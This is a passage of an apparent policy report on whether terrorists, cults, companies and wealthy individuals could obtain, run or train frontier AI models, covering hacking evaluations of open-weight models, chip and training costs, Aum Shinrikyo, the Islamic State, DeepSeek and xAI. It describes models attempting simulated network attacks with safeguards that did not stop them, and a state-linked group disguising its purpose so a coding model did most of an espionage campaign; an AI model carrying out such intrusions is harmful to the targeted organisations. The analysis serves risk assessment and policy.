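The second experiment simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, starting after the attacker had gained access. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

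The testers concluded from this that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real network in some ways. Nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a way through.

The testers switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure the most these models could do, so an ordinary customer would get less help than the scores indicate. Kimi K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal, the gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores.

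One success in ten is also more useful to some attackers than to others. If each attempt really had a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. At Moonshot's listed price of $3 per million input tokens, 22 full-length attempts would cost about $6,600, assuming nearly all the tokens are input. A gang that doesn't care which company it robs can afford that, but an attacker who failed repeatedly against one well-defended target would probably be detected. Ten attempts are also too few to show whether the true success rate is close to 10%.

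### About half a year behind in hacking

Several estimates put open-weight models some months behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 separate hacking tasks and on simulated networks. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 later faced, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

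By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, the upper end of that range, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The size of the gap may reflect two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than earlier models. AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open models would match that improvement. But AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their figures cannot be compared to determine whether the gap has grown.

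Open models lag further in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for early 2026. AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other fields, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

A group that wants a fixed capability can wait out a gap like this. Defenders can use the newer closed models to stay ahead, but they also have to fix the flaws those models find and get the fixes to users. In another study in the same collection, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, using flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users.

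Western governments seem to have accepted that groups will get these capabilities. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think AI's offensive capabilities can be confined to harmless users. That view is hard to dispute for hacking at the level of GLM-5.2.

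### Renting access

Most known misuse of AI involves hosted models, partly because the companies that run them can see it. Outsiders might not know what a group was doing with Kimi K3 on its own machines, so the public record probably understates the misuse of downloaded models.

Attackers have used language models without needing the capacity to train them. Until 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, they mostly used the models as assistants, for example to write more convincing fraudulent emails, translate, research targets or develop malware faster. Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

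Hackers working for governments also rent models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state had misused the same coding tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government bodies. The group disguised the purpose of the work in its instructions to the model and left an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to it, stepping in only for a few decisions. The group broke into a small number of the targets. Some of the model's findings were exaggerated or invented, so people had to check them.

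China had capable models at the time. The group presumably rented an American one because it was better at this work or more convenient. A state's ability to train a model therefore doesn't determine which model its hackers will use. That ability matters more after the host cuts them off, because they can switch to a domestic model. But if a Chinese company has published that model's weights, a criminal gang can use it too.

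Anthropic caught the campaign because it could see how customers were using its model. But once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can host it and set its own rules. When AISI tested open-weight models, it rented them from companies other than their developers.

In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that models like DeepSeek's, which people can run on their own hardware, have ended any hope of detecting their misuse for weapons of mass destruction. They are right about monitoring the model itself, but they overstate the problem for detection in general, because a group still has to buy materials and try to build a weapon, which can still be detected. They also emphasize how little DeepSeek's model cost to train. That matters to DeepSeek's competitors but hardly at all to a group that downloads the finished weights.

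Price is no obstacle for someone who wants advice. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so a 2,000-token question with a 10,000-token answer, including the model's reasoning, costs about 16 cents. The developer has to recover its training costs, but it spreads them over all its customers. The price of a given capability can also fall very fast. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI's costs were $12.50 per task for Claude and 28 cents for DeepSeek, which came out five months later.

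### Gifts from governments

A government with a frontier model could give a copy to an armed group it supports. No case of this is publicly known, but governments do supply such groups with weapons. Iran, for example, has armed Hezbollah and the Houthis with missiles and drones.

A government that gives a model away keeps its own copy, so the cost of training does little to discourage the gift. The loss of control should discourage it, because a group with the weights can use them against anyone, including its sponsor, and can pass them on. If investigators traced an attack to the model, the sponsor might face retaliation. Resolution 1540 might also forbid the gift, but this is unsettled, so Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that the resolution extends to AI.

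Any government other than the American or the Chinese would have to steal a frontier model before giving it to a group, or else offer a weaker model no better than what most groups could already download. A sponsor could be more useful by lending computing power or skilled operators. It could run the model in its own data center and let the group use it, which would also allow the sponsor to cut the group off later. This kind of help would be hard to detect from outside, and protecting American weights would not prevent it if the model was open.

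### The chips needed to run one copy

A group that has the weights still has to run them. The first requirement is enough memory to hold the whole model. For a model with *N* parameters stored at *b* bits each,

memory in bytes = *N* × *b* / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot publishes at roughly 4 bits each. The file is somewhat larger than the formula gives because it includes additional data. The table shows the minimum number of 80-gigabyte chips, such as the H100, needed to hold the weights.

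| How the weights are stored | Memory | 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 TB | 18 |
| The file Moonshot published | 1.56 TB | 20 |
| 8 bits per parameter | 2.8 TB | 35 |

In practice it takes more chips, because the model also needs working memory and the software has to divide the model evenly among the chips. Hyperstack used 32 H100s, rented for a total of $64 an hour. vLLM recommends eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have much more memory, or at least 16 B200s.

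Renting 32 H100s from Hyperstack for a week costs about $11,000 at its cheaper rate, which lets the company take the machines back when it needs them. Buying them at $30,000 to $50,000 each would cost about $1 million to $1.6 million. Either sum would be difficult for a lone attacker but manageable for a well-funded group. The group would also need someone who could set up the machines, though published guides make this much easier than training a model.

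Inference is the one barrier that tends to grow with training cost, because a small model fits on one chip while a model as large as Kimi K3 needs more. But the barrier grows more slowly than training cost, because developers can make models larger without using all of their parameters at once. According to its model card, Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*), though all of them have to be in memory.

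### Advice takes little compute, thousands of agents take a lot

How much inference limits a group depends on what the group wants to do. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. For Kimi K3, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, which a single H100 running at full speed can do in about two seconds. A training run of 10^26 operations uses as much compute as nearly 50 billion such answers.

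Actual machines are far less efficient when they serve one user at a time. Suppose a group's 32 rented chips produced only ten tokens a second. A 10,000-token answer would take 17 minutes and cost about $18, and a few hundred such answers would cost several thousand dollars. Inference is hardly a barrier for a group that mainly needs instructions for a weapon and help when something goes wrong.

Running many agents at once is much more expensive. In Hyperstack's set-up, 32 chips could handle at most 49 requests at the same time, so 10,000 agents working simultaneously would need about 6,500 chips, which would cost around $9 million a month to rent. Renting the model from Moonshot would also be expensive. At the hosted model's usual speed of about 33 tokens a second, an agent that wrote without stopping would use about $43 worth of output a day, so 10,000 of them would cost nearly $13 million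 a month before any charge for input.

These figures are rough. Engineers could serve more agents per chip with a better set-up, and agents spend some of their time waiting for other programs. But Hyperstack's 49 requests would all have to be short to fit in memory, and agents often work with very long texts. A group would probably need thousands of chips in any case, and a cloud company or chip seller is likely to notice a customer of that size.

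Controls on chips can therefore still limit groups that already have a good model, but mainly those that want to operate on a large scale. A campaign against thousands of companies at once, or a long search for new flaws in well-defended software, could need enough compute for these controls to matter. A single attack on a weak target needs far less. States and companies with big data centers have a clear advantage in large operations, but a criminal gang could start with a few agents and pay for more with what it steals.

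Like the cost of training, the cost of running a model of a given capability falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Small models may do worse on obscure facts than on standard tests, so specialised weapons knowledge could take longer to reach them. But if the pattern holds, a model about as capable as Kimi K3 could run on a good home computer by the summer of 2027, and a group that only wanted advice would no longer need a rack of rented chips.

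## Wealthy cults and armed groups

Guarding weights would not stop a violent group that could train its own model. Burtell and Woodside (2023) suggested in *Artificial Influence*, a paper about AI systems that persuade people, that some groups might already be able to afford this. In a short passage on how such systems might spread, they estimated that training GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars, too much for hobbyists but within the budgets of many companies and universities, nearly all governments and "potentially some well-funded terrorist groups".

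They were probably right about the money, but GPT-3 dates from 2020 and few people would now call it dangerous. A frontier training run costs about a hundred times as much as GPT-3 did, while a hobbyist with some savings could probably now match GPT-3. A few million dollars would roughly cover the rented chips for South Korea's A.X K1, a respectable model that is better than GPT-3 but well short of the frontier.

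Burtell and Woodside also mentioned that anyone could run an open model of GPT-3's size on rented chips for under $20 an hour. So even in 2023, a group with millions to spend could run an existing model for much less than it would cost to train one. The far more capable Kimi K3 now costs about $64 an hour to run in the same way.

### Aum Shinrikyo's money and scientists

Evidence on how a violent group would handle a large training run has to come from other big technical projects. The best documented are those of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a yoga school in 1984. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the world was about to end and that the cult should help bring that about sooner. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital.

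Aum's assets exceeded 100 billion yen, according to Japanese government estimates cited in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That was about $1 billion then and would be roughly $2 billion today. Committed members handed over everything they owned. The cult also ran noodle restaurants, sold Asahara's bathwater, charged $10,000 a month for headgear that supposedly matched the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's, and apparently collected $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving town. Some of the wealth was land, which the cult could not have spent quickly.

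Aum's computer business is especially relevant to AI. Japanese press reports, citing the police, said that Aum had paid about $300 million over three years to a Taiwanese company for computers and parts, and nearly $100 million to computer companies elsewhere. Most of this was presumably stock for its shops, so the figures reflect turnover more than wealth. Still, a murderous cult was able to buy computer hardware on this scale, apparently without making any of its suppliers suspicious.

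Aum also attracted scientists. Its "Ministry of Science and Technology" reportedly had more than 300 members. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the think tank CNAS, reconstructs how the weapons programmes worked from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Hideo Murai, who ran the science ministry, was a physicist who had done research at Kobe Steel. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological programme, had studied viruses at Kyoto University, and the chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in chemistry. A newspaper profile said the spokesman, Fumihiro Joyu, had a master's in artificial intelligence, though Danzig and colleagues give his subject as telecommunications.

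They were able, but most had little work experience. Joyu left Japan's space agency after a month, Tsuchiya came from graduate school, and the cult's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, had practised for about a year.

### What five years of weapons work achieved

The biological programme began in 1990 and failed completely. The cult brewed perhaps 450 tons of a liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin. It sprayed the liquid near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, and nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but had no symptoms of poisoning. A later attempt with anthrax also harmed no one.

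The chemical programme did kill people. Sarin killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994, nine months before the subway attack, and members murdered a man in Osaka that December with VX, another nerve agent. The cult also built a factory meant to produce 70 tons of sarin, and about 100 members worked on it. The Senate staff reported that the plant had made sarin before an accident closed it. Danzig and colleagues had also believed it produced a small amount, but after further interviews they concluded that Aum had made all its sarin in the laboratory.

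Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* finds reasons for both comfort and concern in this history. It is concerning that a group with so much money, so many graduates and such willingness to kill could form in a rich and peaceful country. A senior American law enforcement official told the Senate staff that "they weren't on our radar screen". The cult also kept going after each failure. Nakagawa, who knew the programme well, guessed that it would have achieved mass production within a few more years. The subway attack could have been much worse if the cult had not destroyed its purer sarin a few months earlier for fear of a police search.

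Aum Shinrikyo worked for five years and spent a fortune to produce chemical attacks that killed about 20 people. Gunmen and bombers have killed far more with almost no money. Aum is good evidence that large secret weapons projects are hard, but weaker evidence that they are bound to fail.

### Secrecy, rank and missing skills

According to Danzig and colleagues, Aum had little trouble getting money, information or materials, but it lacked a good way to match people to jobs. A company can advertise for a bacteriologist, but Aum had to choose from the members it trusted, so it gave its work on bacteria to Endo, who had trained on viruses. At the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig explained why this mattered: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). Chemistry was easier, Danzig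 added, because a properly trained person can follow a recipe.

Secrecy also made it hard to learn from mistakes. When an attack failed, Endo blamed the sprayers and others blamed the bacteria. They could not easily ask an outside expert who was right.

Asahara promoted people for their religious devotion and loyalty, and the higher-ranked person won technical arguments. Endo's high rank protected his programme however often it failed. Tsuchiya, who ranked low, objected in April 1994 that the cult had chosen the worse of two methods for making sarin. By his account, Murai scolded him severely and the cult went ahead anyway. Tsuchiya had an obvious motive to present himself as the competent one, but his story fits the factory's record. Asahara wanted two tons of sarin a day, the builders hurried, and toxic chemicals leaked through bad welds.

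The police were remarkably passive, yet they still disrupted the cult a lot. It dismantled equipment when it expected a search, and it launched the subway attack before it was ready because members in the armed forces had warned it of a coming raid.

### How a training run differs from a poison factory

Some of these problems would be much milder in AI. During training, developers can continually see how well the model predicts its data, and they can test an unfinished model whenever they like. A group would soon know that something was wrong, even if it did not know why, whereas Aum's biologists sprayed tons of useless liquid over Tokyo. A failed run also would not poison anyone or create a smell that neighbours could report. If the group expected a police search, it could save the partly trained weights on a few drives and resume training elsewhere.

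Aum's other problems would also arise in AI training. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the cult's work as complex engineering, which large training runs also are. A method that works on eight chips can fail on a thousand, much as Tsuchiya's laboratory chemistry failed to scale up to factory production. A leader who sets deadlines to fit prophecies and promotes people for their devotion would also manage a training run badly.

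Disloyalty would also be a problem, and more so in a larger team. Kazuaki Okazaki, a senior member of Aum, took part in the murder of a lawyer and his family, fled with $1.5 million, and then demanded part of the money in exchange for his silence.

AI models might themselves help a group keep its work secret. Danzig and colleagues describe how a group must either bring in outsiders and risk exposure or do without their skills. A group could get a second opinion from a model running on its own machines without revealing its plans to outsiders. That would help with weapons as well as with training AI models, although it would not give members practical experience. It also would not have fixed Aum's tendency to ignore good advice, as the cult did in Tsuchiya's case.

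### The Islamic State

In 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, seized much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria and declared a caliphate. At its height it ruled perhaps eight million people. It taxed and extorted money from them, sold oil and had a ministry for natural resources. Estimates of its income in 2014 range from about $1 billion to $2 billion. It had thousands of foreign recruits, and its workshops mass-produced rockets and mortar bombs to standard designs.

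Islamic State was in some ways closer to a state than to a cult. It had territory, officials and a tax base, and it held Mosul, a city with a large university, for three years. But no government recognised it, so it could not openly sign a contract with a chip company or a cloud provider. From August 2014 a US-led coalition also attacked it from the air, bombing its oil trucks and stores of cash, and a large data center would have been an easy target for those strikes.

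Electricity might not have been the main obstacle. Judging by the power use of frontier clusters, a run of 10^26 operations on 29,000 chips would need about 40 to 50 megawatts, while a $10 million run on 1,700 chips would need two or three. Many people in the group's territory relied on small diesel generators, but the group held a large hydroelectric dam on the Euphrates until 2017. It could probably have powered the smaller cluster if it could have got the chips and hidden the building.

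Aum could buy almost anything because hardly anyone knew that it was violent. Since 1989 it had been a registered religious corporation, with tax advantages and some protection from official interference. About half a year after the subway attack, a Tokyo court ordered that it be stripped of that status, which cleared the way for the government to seize its assets, according to a news report reproduced by Apologetics Index. The Islamic State made its money by openly conquering territory, which also cut it off from legal suppliers. A group that wanted to train a large model would need Aum's access to suppliers throughout the project, so it would have to stay rich and unsuspected for months or years.

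### Both groups could have paid

The table compares each group's resources with what training costs now. Based on the earlier estimates, the final training run for a model as good as the best of two years ago would cost roughly $500,000 to $2 million. A generous allowance for failed attempts and experiments brings the total to $10 million. The third row is for a group that cannot rent chips and has to buy 1,700 of them at $30,000 to $50,000 each.

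| | Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 (about $1 billion in assets) | Islamic State in 2014 ($1 billion to $2 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier run, $500 million | Half of everything it owned | Three to six months' income |
| Two-year-old capability, $10 million | 1% of its assets | Two to four days' income |
| Buying 1,700 chips, $51 million to $85 million | 5 to 9% of its assets | Nine days' to a month's income |

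These comparisons slightly overstate what both groups could have spent. The Islamic State had to pay its fighters and run cities out of that income, and Aum could not sell all its land at once. But adjusting for inflation would raise both figures. Either way, each group could have paid to reproduce an older capability many times over, and a frontier training run would have been a huge but not impossible expense.

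Few violent groups have ever been this rich, and Aum itself was not always. In 1990 it spent about $7 million on a failed election campaign, which Danzig and colleagues say briefly put its finances in serious danger. A typical terrorist group could not afford even the $10 million project. But lack of money would not prevent the richest groups from training a model with a fixed, older capability.

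### Chips, experienced staff and months unnoticed

Money does not guarantee a supply of chips. The Islamic State would have needed smugglers, and it would then have had to get the machines into a war zone. A modern Aum would have an easier time, because export controls sort buyers mostly by country and Japan is a close American ally. Chip controls were designed with China in mind and are poorly suited to catching a respectable-looking company in Tokyo. Buying 1,700 chips would also cost less than a third of what the cult reportedly paid its Taiwanese supplier, so the purchase might look like ordinary trade.

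Experienced staff would be harder to get. Aum recruited clever graduates easily but struggled to recruit people who had already done the job. When its sarin factory had problems, Joyu tried to hire Russian chemical engineers who had made sarin before, but failed to get any. A group training a model could face the same difficulty, though it would matter less for a run on 1,700 chips, because the group could fail several times and learn from its failures.

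A training project would also have to go unnoticed for months. Danzig and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a bomb-maker needs days to produce a weapon, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. A 100-day training run, plus the time to prepare the data and equipment, would take roughly as long as making a biological weapon. Aum stayed largely undisturbed for longer than that, even after its anthrax experiments covered a Tokyo neighbourhood in foul-smelling slime. Bleek reports that the police took samples at the time but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. Police in most rich countries are now far more alert to terrorism, but a small data center looks like thousands of legitimate ones.

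Even a vigilant agency might misjudge such a group. Danzig and colleagues point out that Aum would have seemed strange but harmless to someone who knew only about its search for uranium in Australia, and formidable to someone who knew only about its chemistry. A cult's computer company and rack of chips would cause less alarm than either activity.

Renting compute would remove several of these obstacles. The cloud company supplies the chips, power, cooling and building, and its technicians replace broken machines, so the group would not need to buy a cluster or hold territory. The Islamic State's territory would have been nearly useless for training a model, and an agent with a front company abroad would have been more valuable. But the group would have to get past the cloud company's customer checks, and its payments would leave records. Renting would help a hidden group like Aum much more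 than a notorious one like the Islamic State. Either group would still need people who know how to train a model.

### Why such a group would probably download instead

The main reason for a wealthy group not to train its own model is that the result would be worse than a free one. By the earlier estimate, a developer that spends $10 million on a training run ends up about 14 months behind the frontier. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind. On the same assumptions, a group would have to spend around $200 million on a run to match that model. Aum could have raised that money, a fifth of its fortune, but the resulting model would have been no better than one anyone can download.

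Aum's weapons programmes depended on a few trusted members with scientific training. Developing a model would also have occupied some of them for months before it could help with their other work. Their hardest problems were practical ones in laboratories and workshops, and a model the group had trained itself would be no better at solving these than a downloaded one of equal ability.

Retraining a public model would also be enough for the use that worried Burtell and Woodside. A cult that wanted a tireless recruiter with its leader's voice and doctrine could retrain an existing model on his sermons.

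But groups like Aum do not always choose the sensible option. Aum preferred to make things itself, partly for secrecy and partly because Asahara seems to have thought this quicker and cheaper. It built its own pumps and sprayers, which clogged, overheated and caught fire, and it planned to manufacture as many as 1,000 assault rifles. Its members visited a museum in Belgrade to study Nikola Tesla's ideas for earthquake weapons. A cult like this might well insist on training its own model. The project would probably waste money and skilled people that could have gone into weapons, so a group that downloaded a model might be more dangerous.

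## Companies and very rich individuals

Companies train nearly all frontier models, so a strict line between states and non-state actors would put Anthropic, Google and Moonshot on the same side as Aum Shinrikyo. Few people want the line there, because governments can usually make companies obey. How reliably depends on the company's home government and sometimes on one person.

### What a government can hold on to

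A company that trains large models has bank accounts that a court can freeze and managers whose names are public. Its staff have careers and families, and any of them could testify. Its chips sit in a large building, and it cannot move them quickly. A government can fine, inspect or close the company, or withhold a licence, normally without using force. For the same reasons, threats restrain a company much better than they restrain a terrorist cell.

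This only works if some government is able and willing to act. On Myanmar's border with Thailand, criminal companies protected by local militias run online frauds from compounds with thousands of workers, yet for years the authorities left most of these companies alone. In October 2025 SpaceX cut off more than 2,500 of its Starlink satellite internet terminals near suspected compounds. A foreign supplier could thus put pressure on companies that their host state had failed to control. If the host state approves of what a company does, as Chinese officials seem to approve of distillation, other governments may be able to act only through its suppliers.

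A company can also move abroad. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in China in 2017, left for Japan and later declined to name any headquarters. The United States could still prosecute it because Binance wanted American customers. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to money-laundering and sanctions offences and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, spent four months in prison. But the plea came six years after Binance was founded, and President Trump pardoned Zhao in 2025. An AI company would find it harder to move its data center than an exchange does to move its software, though it could carry its weights abroad on a hard drive.

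Founders who personally control their companies are a further difficulty. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Although the decision can be defended, it was a private citizen's decision about a war. Directors and investors can restrain most chief executives, but when the founder holds most of the votes, the government may be the only outside check left.

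### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund in Hangzhou, which uses AI for trading. Baptista, a Reuters journalist, pieced together the fund's early chip purchases from its websites and social media posts. High-Flyer's first cluster, with 1,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips, cost 200 million yuan and began operating in 2020. A year later the fund completed a second, with about 10,000 A100s, for 1 billion yuan, or roughly $155 million at the time. It bought the chips for both clusters before the United States restricted such chips.

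High-Flyer's engineers also halved the cost of construction with their design for the larger cluster, according to the paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). The design delivered 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own system while using less than 60% as much power.

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, and in December 2024 it released V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) put the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta had used eleven times as many chip-hours, on better chips, to train a Llama model that did no better.

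The $5.576 million became famous as the price of a frontier model, but it leaves out most of what DeepSeek needed:

- DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and the experiments in which it tried out designs, methods and data.
- It owned its chips. Buying 2,048 of them at $30,000 to $50,000 each would cost about $60 million to $100 million.
- V3 learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, in the R1 series, and the figure does not include the cost of training that one.
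- Salaries are missing too.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give some idea of how much the missing research might cost. They estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers, over roughly a year. If the share for V3 was in that range, the research compute behind it cost about $25 million to $58 million. Others have guessed far more. There were reports that DeepSeek had bought 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which would cost at least $1.5 billion, but NSDPI's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) calls them unsubstantiated.

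DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* says that High-Flyer paid for everything, while The Information credits Liang's personal wealth. These are nearly the same thing, because Liang founded and controls the fund. He said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

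By 2026 DeepSeek needed money as well. *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 动察Beating, says that ten of the nearly 300 people credited on DeepSeek's April report on V4 had already left. Richer companies were hiring its researchers, and it could not easily keep them with share options that had no market price. It raised about 51 billion yuan in June, of which Liang supplied 20 billion, and a reported 105.5 billion in the autumn. Together the rounds come to about $23 billion.

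DeepSeek wants to spend much of this on a gigawatt data center in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, but Huawei could at first promise only about 16,000. In three years, DeepSeek has outgrown what one rich man could pay for, and even with the money it is short of chips.

Liang still owns more than 75% of DeepSeek. The only outside investor to get voting rights in the first round was a state-backed AI fund (The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*). The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) reports that state investors supplied 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first. DeepSeek is a non-state actor by the UN's definition, but that description becomes less accurate each year as the state's involvement grows.

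### xAI

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, with 11 co-founders recruited largely from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its first model, Grok-1, appeared that November and was well behind the best models. xAI reached the frontier with Grok 3 in February 2025, just under two years after it was incorporated. On release, Grok 3 ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

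xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1, a converted factory in Memphis that it opened in the summer of 2024 with 100,000 H100s. It had fitted out the building in about four months. At the prices above, the chips would have cost $3 billion to $5 billion. xAI raised about $12 billion from investors during 2024, including Nvidia and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Musk could probably have paid this alone, since Forbes put his fortune at $342 billion in early 2025, but most of that fortune was shares in Tesla and SpaceX, and selling them would have weakened his control of both.

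Musk depended on his suppliers. Nvidia made the chips, Dell and Supermicro built the servers, and the local utility could not at first provide enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines. It ran them for about a year before the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Unlike most buyers, Musk could also draw on another of his companies' orders, and he had Nvidia send his social media company, X, thousands of chips that Tesla had reserved.

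A newcomer who wanted the same position today would need a much bigger site. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. That rate implies about sixteenfold growth by December 2026. Even Musk's xAI stopped being a standalone company when it became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

Musk and Liang show that a determined individual can reach the frontier or come close to it, but both started with more than money. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and ran companies that bought chips in bulk, and Liang had a cluster and a team of engineers before most people had heard of language models. Other Chinese quantitative funds, such as Ubiquant, have also invested heavily in language models, according to Caixin Global's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025).

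High-Flyer collected 11,000 advanced chips with uncomfortably little attention abroad. The purchases were legal and the buyer was respectable. A fund whose owner had Asahara's ambitions could have bought the same chips, though he would have faced Aum's problems with staff and secrecy. Even DeepSeek, which had an attractive goal, could not keep all its researchers.

### How many people could pay

A rough count needs a price for each project and a limit on what people would spend. The estimate used so far is about $500 million for one frontier run. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, likewise puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions. A fair minimum for the research behind such runs is about $5 billion, which is what Denain and Wu think OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

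For a model as good as the best of two years ago, $10 million should cover the final run and many failures. An older CNAS projection, in which the cost of a fixed capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, would put the final run at about $2.6 million. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit founded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, trained Olmo 3 32B, a model well behind the frontier of its day, for a similar amount. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost at $2.75 million if the H100s were rented.

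Forbes's 2025 list has 3,028 billionaires, 15 of them worth at least $100 billion. Large fortunes roughly follow a power law, and a curve through those two points gives

number of people worth at least *W* billion dollars ≈ 3,028 × *W*^−1.15

If nobody spends more than a tenth of their fortune, a $500 million run requires a fortune of at least $5 billion. This limit is realistic, since Liang's 20 billion yuan was about 7% of his 280 billion yuan fortune, as listed by Hurun in October 2026 (郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). A fanatic might spend half, so the table also includes that case.

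| Project | Assumed cost | People who could pay with a tenth of their fortune | With half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier run | $500 million | About 500 | About 3,000 |
| A year of research compute at a frontier company | $5 billion | About 30 | About 200 |
| A capability two years behind the frontier | $10 million | About 40,000 | Hundreds of thousands |

The figure of 40,000 in the last row comes from extending the curve well below a billion dollars. The consultancy Henley & Partners counted 29,350 people worth at least $100 million in 2024, so 40,000 is somewhat high but of the right order of magnitude.

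The price of a frontier run is just as uncertain. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, guesses that the largest models of 2026 took 1.3 × 10^27 operations to train. At the rental rates used earlier, a run of that size would cost $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion, and only about 70 to 110 people could pay for it with a tenth of their wealth. Given Anthropic's disclosure, the guess is best read as an upper limit.

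Many more companies than individuals could pay for a frontier run. The smallest company on Fortune's 2025 list of the world's 500 largest had revenue of about $32 billion, and a $500 million run would take less than 2% of that. Many of the 500 belong to governments, but a few hundred are private firms. So many firms could spend the $10 million needed for the two-year-old capability that their number isn't worth estimating.

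Far fewer than these could actually do it. Most billionaires do not employ anyone who has trained a large model, and many have fortunes that are hard to turn into cash. Chips are also scarce, as DeepSeek found. But the table shows roughly how the barrier changes with the goal. Governments could monitor 500 people and a few hundred large firms, most of them already well known, but nobody could monitor 40,000 people and all their companies.

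### Renting the chips

None of these people would have to build a data center. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies, at a cost of $141 million in the year to September 2025. Denain and Wu estimate that only about $32 million of that went on the final training runs of its published models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the best-resourced developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute, although much of the rest already has users.

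How hard it is to hide training on rented computers depends on what the cloud company checks. American law forbids companies to serve designated terrorist groups, so cloud companies check customers' names against sanctions lists. These checks stop a known terrorist who signs up in his own name, but not a front company whose directors have clean records.

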